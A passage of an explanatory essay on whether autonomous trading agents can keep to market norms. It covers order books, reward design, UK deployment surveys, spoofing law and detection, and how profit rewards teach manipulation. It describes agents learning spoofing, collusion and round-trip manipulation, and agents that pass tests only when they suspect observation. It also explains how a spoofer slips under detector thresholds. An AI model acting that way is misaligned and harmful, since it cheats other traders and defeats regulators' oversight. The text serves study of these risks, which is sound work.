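# Can autonomous trading agents be kept within market norms? Reward design, outside controls and accountability

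## Trading agents, order books and the decisions left to software

An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses orders and sends them to a market without a person approving each one. Banks, funds and private traders have run such software for decades, and most of it follows rules that people wrote. Newer agents learn their behaviour from a reward such as profit, or work from instructions in ordinary English, and the people who deploy them cannot always predict which orders they will send. Regulators and researchers therefore ask whether such an agent can pursue its owner's gain without deceiving other traders, weakening competition or making the market disorderly, and whether somebody can identify it and stop it when it goes wrong. A participant that meets all of these conditions can be called a "good market citizen".

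### How an order book works

Most share, futures and crypto exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, by price. Here is a very small one:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | £100.02 | 200 |
| Buy | £100.00 | 300 |
| Buy | £99.99 | 600 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, here £100.00. The best ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here £100.02. The gap between them is the spread, and traders often use the midpoint, £100.01, as shorthand for "the price".

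A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. If a trader sends a limit order to buy 100 shares at £100.01, no seller in the book will accept that price, so the order waits there and becomes the new best bid. The sender can cancel it, usually at no cost, until somebody trades with it. A market order has no price limit and trades at once with the best orders available. Suppose a trader sends a market order to buy 300 shares when the book is as shown in the table. It takes 200 at £100.02 and 100 at £100.03, for an average of about £100.023. The best ask is now £100.03, and the midpoint has risen by half a penny. This rise is the order's price impact, which would have been larger for a bigger order.

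Many of the orders in a typical book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time. A market maker that bids £100.00 a share and asks £100.02, for 100 shares each way, earns £2 if both orders fill. It loses money if the price drops after it has bought and before it has sold, so it keeps moving its quotes as the book changes. People are too slow to do this, which is one reason software took over the job early.

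A trader can also move prices in this market without trading. If an order to buy 5,000 shares appears at £99.99, other participants may read it as heavy demand and raise their own bids, and the sender can then cancel. Placing such an order with no intention of trading is spoofing, which is illegal in the major markets. An agent that learns from experience can learn how the book responds to its own orders, just as it learns other regularities in its data.

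### Rules, rewards and mandates

A program with fixed rules does what its programmer specified. It might split an order for 50,000 shares into 500 pieces and send one a minute, or quote prices a penny either side of the midpoint and stop once it holds 1,000 shares. Such programs can fail badly, but an investigator can read the code and find the instruction responsible.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning contains no such instruction. Its designer specifies the state, which is what the agent observes at each moment, such as the prices and quantities at the top of the book, its own holdings and the time left in the day. The designer also lists the available actions (buy, sell, post or cancel a limit order, wait) and defines the reward, a number the agent receives after each action, commonly the change in the value of its cash and holdings. The agent then trades repeatedly, usually in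 a simulated market. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action, to increase the total reward over time, so the designer does not choose the policy directly.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the easiest version to follow. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent receives a reward $r$, lands in a new state $s'$, and corrects the entry:

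$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones; both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the entry for "post a bid" is 2, the agent earns 1, and the best entry in its new state is 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracket comes to $1 + 3.6 - 2 = 2.6$, and the entry rises to 2.26. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another at random to learn what the others are worth. A real order book has far too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network instead. If the reward is profit, the formula doesn't account for how the agent made it, so an order that made money by misleading other traders raises its entry just as much as one that made the same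 money from a good forecast.

A language-model agent starts from a mandate, the goal and limits that a person or firm sets in advance. The mandate is written in words, such as "grow this account over the quarter, hold no more than 10% in any one share, and do not borrow." The model has already been trained on text, generally by another company. The software around it supplies the mandate, recent prices, news and the account balance, and the model replies with text. Some of that text is a command to a tool, such as a broker's order interface. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

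*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats these agents as the third generation of financial automation, after rule-based algorithms and machine-learning predictors. In Gong's account, the generations differ mainly in how much of the work they automate, and only secondarily in how sophisticated the model is. A predictor outputs a forecast for someone else to use, while an agent may also gather the information, form the strategy and place the trade. Real systems also mix these types. For example, a language model might choose the target holding while a fixed-rule program splits the order into smaller ones.

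A trading firm cannot control some of the behaviour of an agent built on a language model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, points out that the model's provider can update it while every setting at the firm stays the same, and that changing which component receives which information can change the financial outcome even with an identical model. Han's evidence comes from credit decisions, not trades. In one experiment, a routine refresh of the model shifted a loan applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lender's threshold, and an auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal. The same could presumably happen with orders, and a firm may no longer have the model behind a sale by the time an exchange asks why the agent sold.

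### Four levels of authority

How much this matters depends on what the software may do by itself. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated authority, and gives an example from trading for each:

| Level | What the software does | How an order reaches the market |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves market data | A person decides on it and sends it |
| Recommend | Proposes trades | A person accepts the proposal and sends it |
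| Act with approval | Submits approved orders | A person approves it, then the software sends it |
| Act autonomously | Executes and adapts | The software sends it under a mandate |

Human sign-off means that a person approves a particular order before it is sent. Every level except the one in the bottom row includes it, and only software at that level counts as an autonomous trading agent. The same language model could be used at any of the four levels.

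Other scales divide the levels differently, so deployment figures are easy to misread. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of language-model agents that handle money, uses levels from 0 (the agent only advises) to 3 (the agent manages a portfolio and people set high-level goals and constraints). At Level 1, called "supervised", the agent can already execute pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. Approving a type of trade in advance is giving a mandate, because nobody has looked at the particular order. If the test is whether a person signs off each order, much of Level 1 belongs in the bottom row of the table, however tight the limits are.

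Older fixed-rule programs that split up orders throughout the day also trade without a person approving each order. Trading firms gave up that approval long ago for the sake of speed, but they still had a person who had written the rule and could explain it. Firms lose much of that too with a learning agent or a language-model agent. Restoring approval would not necessarily solve the problem because, as Han argues, approval is only for show when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision.

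### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

The best public evidence on wholesale markets, where banks, funds and dealers trade with one another, comes from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April, reports that the committee saw little evidence of firms using advanced AI for core financial decisions such as underwriting, or in core trading and investment. By "advanced" the committee meant complex deep-learning, generative and agentic systems, so the finding does not cover older trading algorithms. One main reason, in the committee's view, was that firms found these systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk.

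The committee did not expect this to last. It thought the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, because firms intended to deploy more and better technology could change their view of whether deployment was worthwhile. It also argued against leaving the matter to firms, because a firm that deploys an agent collects the profit while everybody else bears some of the harm, such as a market more prone to sharp movements. The FPC therefore asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, to examine agentic AI in payments and financial markets specifically. That April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported the Bank's reply to members of parliament who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations and working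 with foreign counterparts on how agents might affect trading, including by herding.

In the autumn, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but the detailed findings, including those on agents, come from the 105 that completed the full survey and describe those firms, not the sector. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. It applies the 80% figure to decision-support agents alone, whereas Legal 500 applies it to agents of any kind.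 Business Quarter's shares add up to well over 100%, so firms with several kinds of agent must be counted more than once.

None of those categories is about trading as such, and an agent that acts "within defined restrictions" may well do so without sign-off. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, has a more useful figure. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. This fits the committee's reading in the spring, with two reservations. The respondents were financial firms in general, presumably including many that do little trading, so the share among trading firms could be higher. Lewis Silkin also reports that the ten largest respondents had 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, so a count of firms is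 a poor guide to volume.

The FPC returned to the subject in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, writing that agents had become notably more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control them, singly and in groups. Its view of deployment had apparently hardly changed. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considered agentic AI "limited" in systemically important functions, and that it wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms hand over. It also warned that markets could be harmed even if each agent worked as intended. Two weeks earlier Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the committee, had similarly warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*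 (Jakubowski, 2026). These are forecasts about agents that few firms yet run. To study them, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements have had to build simulated markets, in Project Logos, with AI agents as the portfolio managers.

The evidence from outside Britain is less clear. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, another law firm's summary, describes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had got beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% were mostly fintechs with products for well-defined, repeatable tasks. The figures cover agents used for any purpose, so they don't measure use in trading.

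Some agent products are available in retail brokerage, where members of the public trade through an app or website, but few counts of their use have been published. The US broker Robinhood has introduced agentic accounts. In Britain, the FCA's *The Mills Review* said consumers "will soon" gain agents that act on their behalf, and the pilots that the FCA has singled out among applications to its testing programmes concern payments. Some institutions restrict third-party automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter.

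Trading agents face the fewest obstacles in crypto markets, because software that holds the keys to a digital wallet can trade without a broker's consent. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets anyone deploy a language-model agent that controls a wallet. They also examined payment protocols for agents and found that, in early 2026, several were still drafts or research proposals, one initiated by Coinbase had early adopters, and the most mature was live on a single blockchain. They repeat one figure for activity, which they call unaudited, of over $3 million in transactions between agents on a platform called Virtuals. The figure comes from the people who proposed a new standard for such transactions and cited the unprotected money as the reason to adopt it. It measures commerce between agents, which need not involve an order book.

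The same caution applies to the percentages of "bot" accounts that commentators quote for crypto exchanges and for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Publishers of these figures have to infer them from trading records, using a cut-off for speed, regularity or hours of activity, and a different cut-off gives a different figure. One operator can run a hundred accounts, so bots' share of accounts may be far from their share of trading. A wallet that posts orders every two seconds through the night is almost certainly run by software, but its record does not show whether a fixed rule, a trained policy or a language model picked the prices.

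## What "good market citizen" means in practice

An exchange's records show which orders arrived, when, and what happened to them, but not why the sender placed them. Judging whether an agent is a good market citizen therefore requires turning that norm into duties that can be checked against the exchange's records or the firm's own. The table lists seven such duties, with some of the main rules behind each.

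| Duty | Rule or code | What one can measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no deceptive orders | US Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C); UK market abuse rules | Large or layered orders cancelled soon after a trade on the other side | Why the sender cancelled |
| Do not trade with yourself | Bans on wash trades; exchange rules | Trades with the same account on both sides | Separate accounts with one owner |
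| Use no inside information | US Rule 10b-5; UK Market Abuse Regulation | Trades just before price-moving news; what the agent had read | Whether it would have traded anyway |
| Do not coordinate like a cartel | Competition law | Profits above the competitive level | Whether anybody agreed to anything |
| Do not amplify shocks | Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(B); the EU's MiFID II | Share of the selling in a fall; quotes withdrawn | What the price would have done without the agent |
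| Stay within the mandate | Client agreement; brokers' risk limits | Breaches of limits on holdings, order size or losses | Trades that obey the limits and defeat their purpose |
| Be identifiable and stoppable | MiFID II; US market access rules | Orders traceable to a firm and a model version; time needed to stop | Holdings that remain after the orders have gone |

Much of the last two rows is already routine compliance work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, cites the market access controls of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), guidance from the US brokers' self-regulator FINRA, and MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. Together, these require pre-trade risk limits, kill switches, surveillance for manipulative patterns and thorough records.

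Avoiding self-matches is probably the easiest duty to check. In the order book above, the best ask was 200 shares at £100.02. If the agent placed that order and now sends a market order to buy 300 shares, it buys the first 200 from itself. The exchange reports a trade of 200 shares although they still have the same owner, and other participants may mistake it for real interest in the share. An agent can do this by accident if its software doesn't compare new orders with the ones it already has in the book, so a self-match is evidence of a fault but only sometimes of deliberate manipulation.

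Trading on inside information is harder to prove. Among thousands of purchases, some will come just before good news by luck, so timing alone proves little. A log of what the agent had read is better evidence, and for a language-model agent the log can include every document that the software supplied. But a confidential email in the log does not prove that the email caused the trade. Coordination poses a different problem, because competition law generally requires an agreement and traders may keep profits high without one.

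It is easy to check whether an agent follows the letter of its mandate, but an agent can do that and still miss the mandate's purpose. An agent told to hold no more than 10% of a portfolio in any one share can put 10% into each of ten oil companies, pass every check, and leave its owner with a portfolio that depends heavily on the price of oil.

The natural measure of an agent's duty to be stoppable is how long it takes to stop it. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital released faulty trading software and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took to stop it, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*. A drill held when the market is quiet may underestimate the time needed in a real emergency, and cancelling an agent's orders doesn't remove the shares it has already bought.

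### One spoofing cycle, order by order

Whether deceptive orders count as spoofing depends on the trader's intent. The US statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Willkie's *To Spoof or Not to Spoof*, 2019). Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) gives several examples, including submitting or cancelling bids and offers to overload an exchange's quotation system. The CFTC declined to require that the trader also intended to manipulate the price, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions CFTC Provides Final Interpretative Guidance* (2013).

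Traders routinely cancel orders for good reasons, and many place an order knowing that they will withdraw it if the market moves. Thompson Coburn's *Was that trader really 'spoofing'?* (2016) interprets spoofing as requiring an unqualified intention to cancel, so such a conditional plan would not count.

The FCA published a cycle from the trading of Michael Coscia, a futures trader, that took 609 milliseconds. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) reproduces it. Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies trading agents. A lot is the unit in which the contract trades, and each midpoint is measured at the end of the step.

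| Time (ms) | Event | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coscia bids for 17 lots at 115.86 | 115.870 |
| 23–231 | He offers 122 lots at 115.89, 85 at 115.88 and 54 at 115.87 | 115.870 |
| 232–234 | His bid fills: he buys 17 lots at 115.86 | |
| 257–265 | He cancels all three offers | 115.850 |
| 294 | He offers 17 lots at 115.88 | 115.850 |
| 316–550 | He bids for 99 lots at 115.82, 88 at 115.83 and 122 at 115.86 | 115.865 |
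| 579 | His offer fills: he sells 17 lots at 115.88 | |
| 593–609 | He cancels all three bids | 115.885 |

In the first half, Coscia wanted to buy 17 lots and displayed 261 for sale, about fifteen times as many. Other participants saw what looked like heavy supply, and somebody sold to him at 115.86. He then displayed bids for 309 lots at 115.86 and below, and sold his 17 lots at 115.88, making 0.02 on each.

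That 0.02 equaled the spread when the cycle began, with the best bid at 115.86 and the best ask at 115.88. An honest market maker would have had to wait for somebody to trade at each price, but Coscia used the large orders to induce others to trade with him.

No single line of the table looks wrong. Anyone may bid for 17 lots, offer 122 lots a little above the market, or withdraw an offer a quarter of a second later. The intent behind one large order would be enough to make it illegal, but nothing in the order reveals that intent. The evidence comes from the sequence, in which the large orders are always on the opposite side of the market from the small one and the trader withdraws them once it has filled. Repetition strengthens the evidence, because a single withdrawal could be a change of mind. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Relief*, the CFTC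 alleged that David Skudder, a soybean futures trader, ran a scheme from 2014 to 2019, and it cited hundreds of occasions.

A detector has to turn this sequence into thresholds. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulated order book for testing controls on trading agents, start from orders that could not trade at once when the agent sent them. Such an order counts as suspect if a trade by the same agent on the opposite side came after it and before its cancellation, if less than 10% of it had filled, and if the agent cancelled it within 180 seconds. Any of three patterns then raises an alert:

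- One suspect order sits within three ticks (price steps) of the best price on its side and is at least three times the reference depth, which is the median quantity that other traders have at the best bid and ask.
- Suspect orders on one side occupy at least three different prices.
- Two or more suspect orders within three ticks of the best price have a combined unfilled quantity of at least three times the largest reference depth among them.

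The first half of Coscia's cycle meets the second test. He entered offers at three prices before his purchase, none of them filled, and the oldest lasted 234 milliseconds. A market maker with honest offers at the same three prices can also trigger the alert. If its bid fills and bad news then arrives, it withdraws the offers to post lower ones, which leaves the same pattern in the record. A spoofer who uses two prices avoids this test and, with small enough orders, the other two tests. Nandi and colleagues say that their patterns are not a complete legal test and do not estimate intent.

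By contrast, the same section of the US Act bans trades that "violate bids or offers", such as paying more than the lowest price on offer. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, reads this as strict liability, meaning that the trader's state of mind is irrelevant. A program could check compliance from prices alone. The ban on disorderly trading does depend on the trader's state of mind. It covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly execution during the closing period, according to the statutory text quoted in Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015).

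### Wellman's ladder

Coscia chose his method. Wellman was interested in how far a machine might go by itself in search of the same kind of profit, and he used arbitrage as the example. If a share costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, an arbitrage agent buys in the first, sells in the second and keeps $2, less its costs. Wellman put the possible behaviour of such an agent on four levels, from the least to the most aggressive:

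1. The agent searches passively for price gaps that already exist.
2. It tries to widen gaps by setting off price movements, for example by spoofing.
3. It tries to create new gaps, by introducing new financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting the market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

Agents at every level have the same goal, but a first-level agent takes prices as given, and the higher an agent's level, the more of the market it treats as something it can change. First-level arbitrage also benefits others, because buying at $30 and selling at $32 pushes the two prices together. A second-level agent creates the gap it then closes, so this benefit disappears. In a profile of Wellman's project, Kumar describes further steps a more capable agent might learn, such as placing artificial items on the market to mislead traders or hacking accounts to report false events that move prices.

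The ladder ranks aggression, which is not quite the same as illegality. Banks openly and lawfully invent financial instruments, some of which create price gaps, so an agent on the third level might break no rule while one on the second commits an offence. An agent can also skip levels. If spreading false news is more profitable than spoofing and the agent has access to a social media account, a reward for profit won't make it try spoofing first.

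Wellman later took up the ethics of such agents in a paper with Uday Rajan, a finance professor at Michigan. It appeared in the journal issue *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, whose editors, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, explain why Wellman and Rajan thought markets a good case for studying autonomous agents in general. Regulators were already struggling to distinguish legitimate innovation from manipulation by people in a complex system running at electronic speed. With a learning agent, they must also decide what counts as intentional. The editors' reservation is that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted, when AI may strain it enough to raise questions about its underlying values.

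### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, the departing FPC member who warned about trading agents in November 2026, had worked through the problem two and a half years earlier in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter (Hall, 2024). He imagined two trading agents built from deep neural networks. He made clear that this was a thought experiment about future systems and that he was not seeing such agents in the market.

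The first, "Val", trades on value. Its designers train it on past prices and every readable document about companies and economies, until it can estimate what an asset should be worth. They limit its risk and losses, and may refine it by having people choose between pairs of its proposed actions. Val buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones, which moves prices towards fair value. Because it does this better than people, investors move their money to it and similar agents, and human traders leave.

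Hall thought the resulting market would be more efficient and more fragile. Neural networks can fail abruptly. Researchers had changed an image of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. A similarly tiny change in prices might switch Val from "buy" to "strong sell", and observers couldn't easily tell whether this was an error or an insight. Hall also expected successful agents to resemble one another, whereas human traders make different mistakes because each has only part of the available knowledge and reasons about it differently. He admitted that the loss of this diversity was his intuition, and that Val and similar agents might turn out just as varied.

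The second agent, "Flo", studies other traders, predicts who will have to buy or sell, and trades ahead of them. If an asset is already cheap but Flo expects more selling, Flo sells too and drives the price further from fair value. Training among other agents could also teach it to collude. In Hall's worst case, Flo learns that its largest profits come in unstable markets. It would then have an incentive to make any shock worse, and since this incentive wouldn't affect its trading on ordinary days, its managers might not find out until a crisis.

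Both agents do what their owners want. Each trader tries to earn a return, while the public needs a stable and efficient market. Most of the time, seeking returns serves that need reasonably well. But Hall argued that profit is only a proxy for the public good, and that a system that pursues a proxy hard enough may undermine the goal the proxy stood for.

Hall was cautiously optimistic about training agents such as Flo to follow market rules. He suggested that regulators or exchanges could require agents to learn their rule books through a method the AI company Anthropic described in 2022, in which a model is trained to follow a written "constitution" by criticising its own answers against it. He wasn't sure a requirement was necessary, because regulators already hold trading managers to the rules, so managers should be using them in training anyway. He expected each firm to need its own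 version. Managers would have to revise the training whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what regulators intended, and repeat it because neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new. He also wanted limits on losses, human oversight and a kill switch, and he held the manager who deployed the agent responsible for its conduct.

Even after training, it would be unclear what the agent had learned. Hall wanted tests of whether it behaves as if it values "regulatory compliance itself, rather than just not getting caught". Suppose a manipulative trade would earn £1,000 and the penalty is £50,000. An agent that only avoids punishment compares the gain with the expected penalty. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is £2,500 and the agent obeys the rule. At 1% it is £500 and the agent makes the trade. An agent that had learned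 to value compliance would refuse in both cases, so a tester could vary the apparent chance of detection and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

The weakness of testing is that the agent may recognize the test. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being observed will pass, and more tests of the same kind won't help much. Hall acknowledged that preventing AI systems from evading oversight by deception was an unsolved problem across AI safety, and advised financial regulators to follow research in that field.

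Hall later argued, in the Academy of Social Sciences webinar *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, that finance was a good place to work on it. People who try to align AI with human values usually have no agreed set of rules to aim at, he observed, whereas in finance "we know what we're trying to achieve". He reasoned that if agents can't follow regulators' written rules, human morals will be harder still. This seems right but incomplete. The rules contain words like "intent" and "orderly", and the spoofing cycle suggests that much work remains to turn a written rule into a test.

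### How much the norm demands

Val could cause a crash without breaking any rules. One view is that its owner would have done nothing wrong, because a firm only has to obey published rules, and regulators should change any rules that allow harm. The advantage of this view is that a firm can know in advance what it must do. The other view is that participants should also protect the quality of the market. Hall leaned towards this view when he said that managers should watch for erratic behaviour and act to protect the market as well as themselves.

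Concern for market quality can also lead to calls for looser rules. *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* (Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet, 2016) uses market quality as its only standard and concludes that the law is too hard on spoofing. It compares spoofing with bluffing in poker. Using a marked deck is cheating because nobody who knew about it would agree to play, but players accept bluffing as part of the game. The paper argues that a limit order cannot be a lie because it is an offer and asserts nothing. Anyone can accept the offer, so the spoofer gambles on being able to cancel in time. For example, anyone fast enough could have bought Coscia's 54 lots at 115.87 during the 34 milliseconds they were on offer.

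They also see a benefit in spoofing and find the law against it inconsistent. Algorithms that fall for spoofing lose money, and firms replace them with better ones. If regulators protect the weaker algorithms, the market keeps programs that are prone to misread orders, perhaps most dangerously in a panic. The inconsistency they see is that nobody objects to iceberging, which also misleads other traders. An investor who wants to sell a million shares, for example, may sell them in small pieces to hide the total.

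Their alternative has three conditions. A strategy should be prudent, with monitoring and acceptable losses. It should not block other people's access to the market, which rules out flooding an exchange with messages. And it should not bypass open price discovery, which counts against private venues called dark pools. To discourage excessive order cancelling, they would have exchanges charge firms that send more than, say, 50 messages per trade, regardless of intent.

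Cooper and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection, that burglary makes people buy better locks but this is no argument for legalising it. They answer that the comparison fails because competition between trading algorithms improves the market overall. But this assumes that spoofing contributes to the improvement, which is the point in dispute, and they concede that there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Later evidence goes against them. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, reviews several studies, mostly simulations, and concludes that spoofing by agents makes markets less efficient, hampers price discovery and increases volatility. This evidence is not decisive, because simulated traders may be easier to fool than real ones.

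The poker comparison has other problems. If traders consent to a market's official rules by entering it, then where those rules prohibit spoofing, they have consented to a market without it. At most, the argument from consent would allow an exchange to permit bluffing openly and see which traders joined. Iceberging also differs from spoofing because the seller withholds information but every visible piece of the order is really for sale, whereas a spoofer adds false information. And a bluff at a poker table affects only the players, while companies and savers who never trade at such speeds rely on market prices.

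Making an algorithm harder to fool can also leave it with less information. One that ignores the order book is immune to spoofing but can't use the information in honest orders. According to Kumar, Wellman expected an arms race between manipulators and the systems that look for them. A spoofer that learns can adapt as quickly as its targets.

The two sides disagree most about what an agent should do in a crash. Cooper and colleagues think high-frequency traders have no duty to keep quoting when prices are falling fast, because that would mean insuring everyone else against losses. Human market makers also withdrew in bad markets. Hall's concern with amplification suggests the opposite, but his own safeguards make the duty hard to state. He wants every agent to have a stop-loss limit, which forces it to sell once its losses reach a set amount, and he also warns that similar stop-loss rules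 at many firms can make them all sell at once. An agent that follows its mandate exactly may therefore make a crash worse.

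## How a reward for profit can lead an agent to manipulate prices

An agent rewarded for profit learns to do whatever raises the value of its cash and holdings. If its orders are too small to move the price, it can only do this by predicting the price well. A larger agent can also do it by changing the price, since its own orders affect the terms on which it trades later. Training then reinforces orders that move the price in the agent's favour, as long as the gain exceeds the cost of moving it.

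An agent can profit from manipulating a price by misleading other traders with orders it later cancels. Coscia did this, and an agent trained by the computer scientist David Byrd learned to do it in simulation. An agent can also hold a contract whose payout depends on the price. The simplest method uses only real purchases and sales and doesn't require deceiving anyone.

### A profit from price impact alone

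Suppose the price is 100 and every trade changes it permanently. An order to buy $q$ lots raises the price by $\sqrt{q}$, and an order to sell $q$ lots lowers it by the same amount. Each order fills midway between the prices before and after it. The agent buys four lots one at a time, then sells all four in one order.

| Trade | Price before | Price after | Fill price per lot | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
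| Buy 1 | 100 | 101 | 100.5 | −100.5 |
| Buy 1 | 101 | 102 | 101.5 | −101.5 |
| Buy 1 | 102 | 103 | 102.5 | −102.5 |
| Buy 1 | 103 | 104 | 103.5 | −103.5 |
| Sell 4 | 104 | 102 | 103 | +412 |

The purchases cost 408 and the sale brings in 412, so the agent earns 4 without forecasting the price. This works because the four small orders raise the price by 4, while one order of the same total size lowers it by only 2. If price impact were linear, the sale would lower the price by 4, fill at 102 and bring in 408, leaving no profit.

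With $n$ lots instead of four, the profit is $n(n-\sqrt{n})/2$, which comes to 96 for 16 lots and 4,500 for 100. The agent can also start by selling. If it sells four lots one at a time, starting at a price of 100, and buys them back in one order, it takes in 392 and pays 388. The agent can exploit any nonlinear relationship between order size and price impact. If impact grew faster than size, for example, it would buy in one large order and sell in small ones.

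How easily an agent learns this depends partly on how its reward values the lots it holds. If the reward is the change in cash plus holdings at the current price, the four purchases earn 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, because each one raises the price of everything the agent already owns. The sale then costs 4. If impact is linear, the purchases still earn 8 in total, but the sale costs 8. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards, or whose training episodes end before it has to sell, can therefore learn to push the price up even when the round trip earns nothing. Designers can reduce this risk by valuing holdings at what a sale would bring.

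### The no-manipulation condition

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, proved the general result. They define a price manipulation as a round trip (a series of trades that buys and sells equal amounts) with a positive expected profit. The definition doesn't mention deception or intent, so a round trip can meet it without being illegal.

A trade can have a permanent effect on later prices and an immediate effect on the price the trader pays, which can include a temporary part. If the permanent effect depends only on the size of the trade, and this relation stays the same over time, the relation must be linear. Otherwise, a trader who can trade often enough can expect to profit from a round trip, and can enlarge it so that the expected profit grows without limit and faster than the risk. Everybody would want to make that trade in unlimited size, so no market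 could survive with such prices. The temporary part need not be linear.

Linear permanent impact rules out manipulation if buying and selling have symmetrical impact and trades fill no better than midway between the old price and the new one. Trades in the example fill exactly midway, so its linear version breaks even, and any further cost would make it lose money.

The protection fails if trades move the price less as time passes. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at 10, and a purchase of $q$ lots raises it by $q$ in each of the first two periods. In the third period, trades don't move it. A trader who buys three lots in each of the first two periods pays 13 and then 16 per lot, or 87 in total, and sells all six at 16 for 96, even though impact is linear in every period. Liquidity in real markets does vary over the day, but the strategy is profitable only if the change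 is large enough to cover its costs.

*Optimal attacks* shows that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still permit profitable round trips, because today's trades can trigger other participants' trading rules tomorrow. For example, if a fund must sell once the price falls below 95, an agent can sell until the price drops below that level and then buy from the fund. The stop-loss limits that Hall wanted for every agent are rules of this kind.

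### What the example leaves out

The agent in the example pays no spread. It trades eight lots in all, so a half-spread of 0.5 on each would eliminate the profit of 4. The example also leaves out noise: in a real market, the price moves for many other reasons while the agent holds its four lots.

A trade's impact on the price also fades. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) cites models in which about two-thirds of the peak impact remains in the long run, though estimates vary. If a third of the rise from 100 to 104 disappeared before the sale, the agent would start selling at about 102.67 and receive 406.67, less than the 408 it had paid.

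The most important omission concerns split orders. Researchers do find a square-root law in trading data, but it describes the whole of a large order that a trader has split into pieces. In the version Abbade and Costa use, the price moves by

$$I(Q) = Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

where $Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ the average daily volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility and $Y$ a constant usually between 0.5 and 1. An order for 1% of a day's volume in a share with 2% daily volatility would move the price by 0.1% to 0.2%, however the trader divided it. In the example, the four purchases would then lift the price to 102 instead of 104. If the price followed the square root at each stage, they would cost about 405.15, and a sale that took the price back to 100 would bring 404. The agent would lose money.

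A market can therefore follow the square-root law without being open to manipulation. Mastromatteo, Bouchaud, Donier and Bonart (2014) built a model of such a market and proved that it is free of price manipulation. In the model, the supply that traders are willing to offer is thin near the current price and increases in proportion to the distance from it. A buyer moves the price quickly at first and more slowly later, which produces the square root. The example is profitable because it applies the square root to each trade separately and assumes that none of the impact fades.

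### Agents that learned round trips

Two studies from July 2026 trained agents in markets with this weakness. According to Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the designers of a 2016 experiment gave their agent ready-made spoofing actions, and it learned only when to use them. In a 2020 experiment, an algorithm found a pump-and-dump pattern itself by trading against simulated traders who followed trends.

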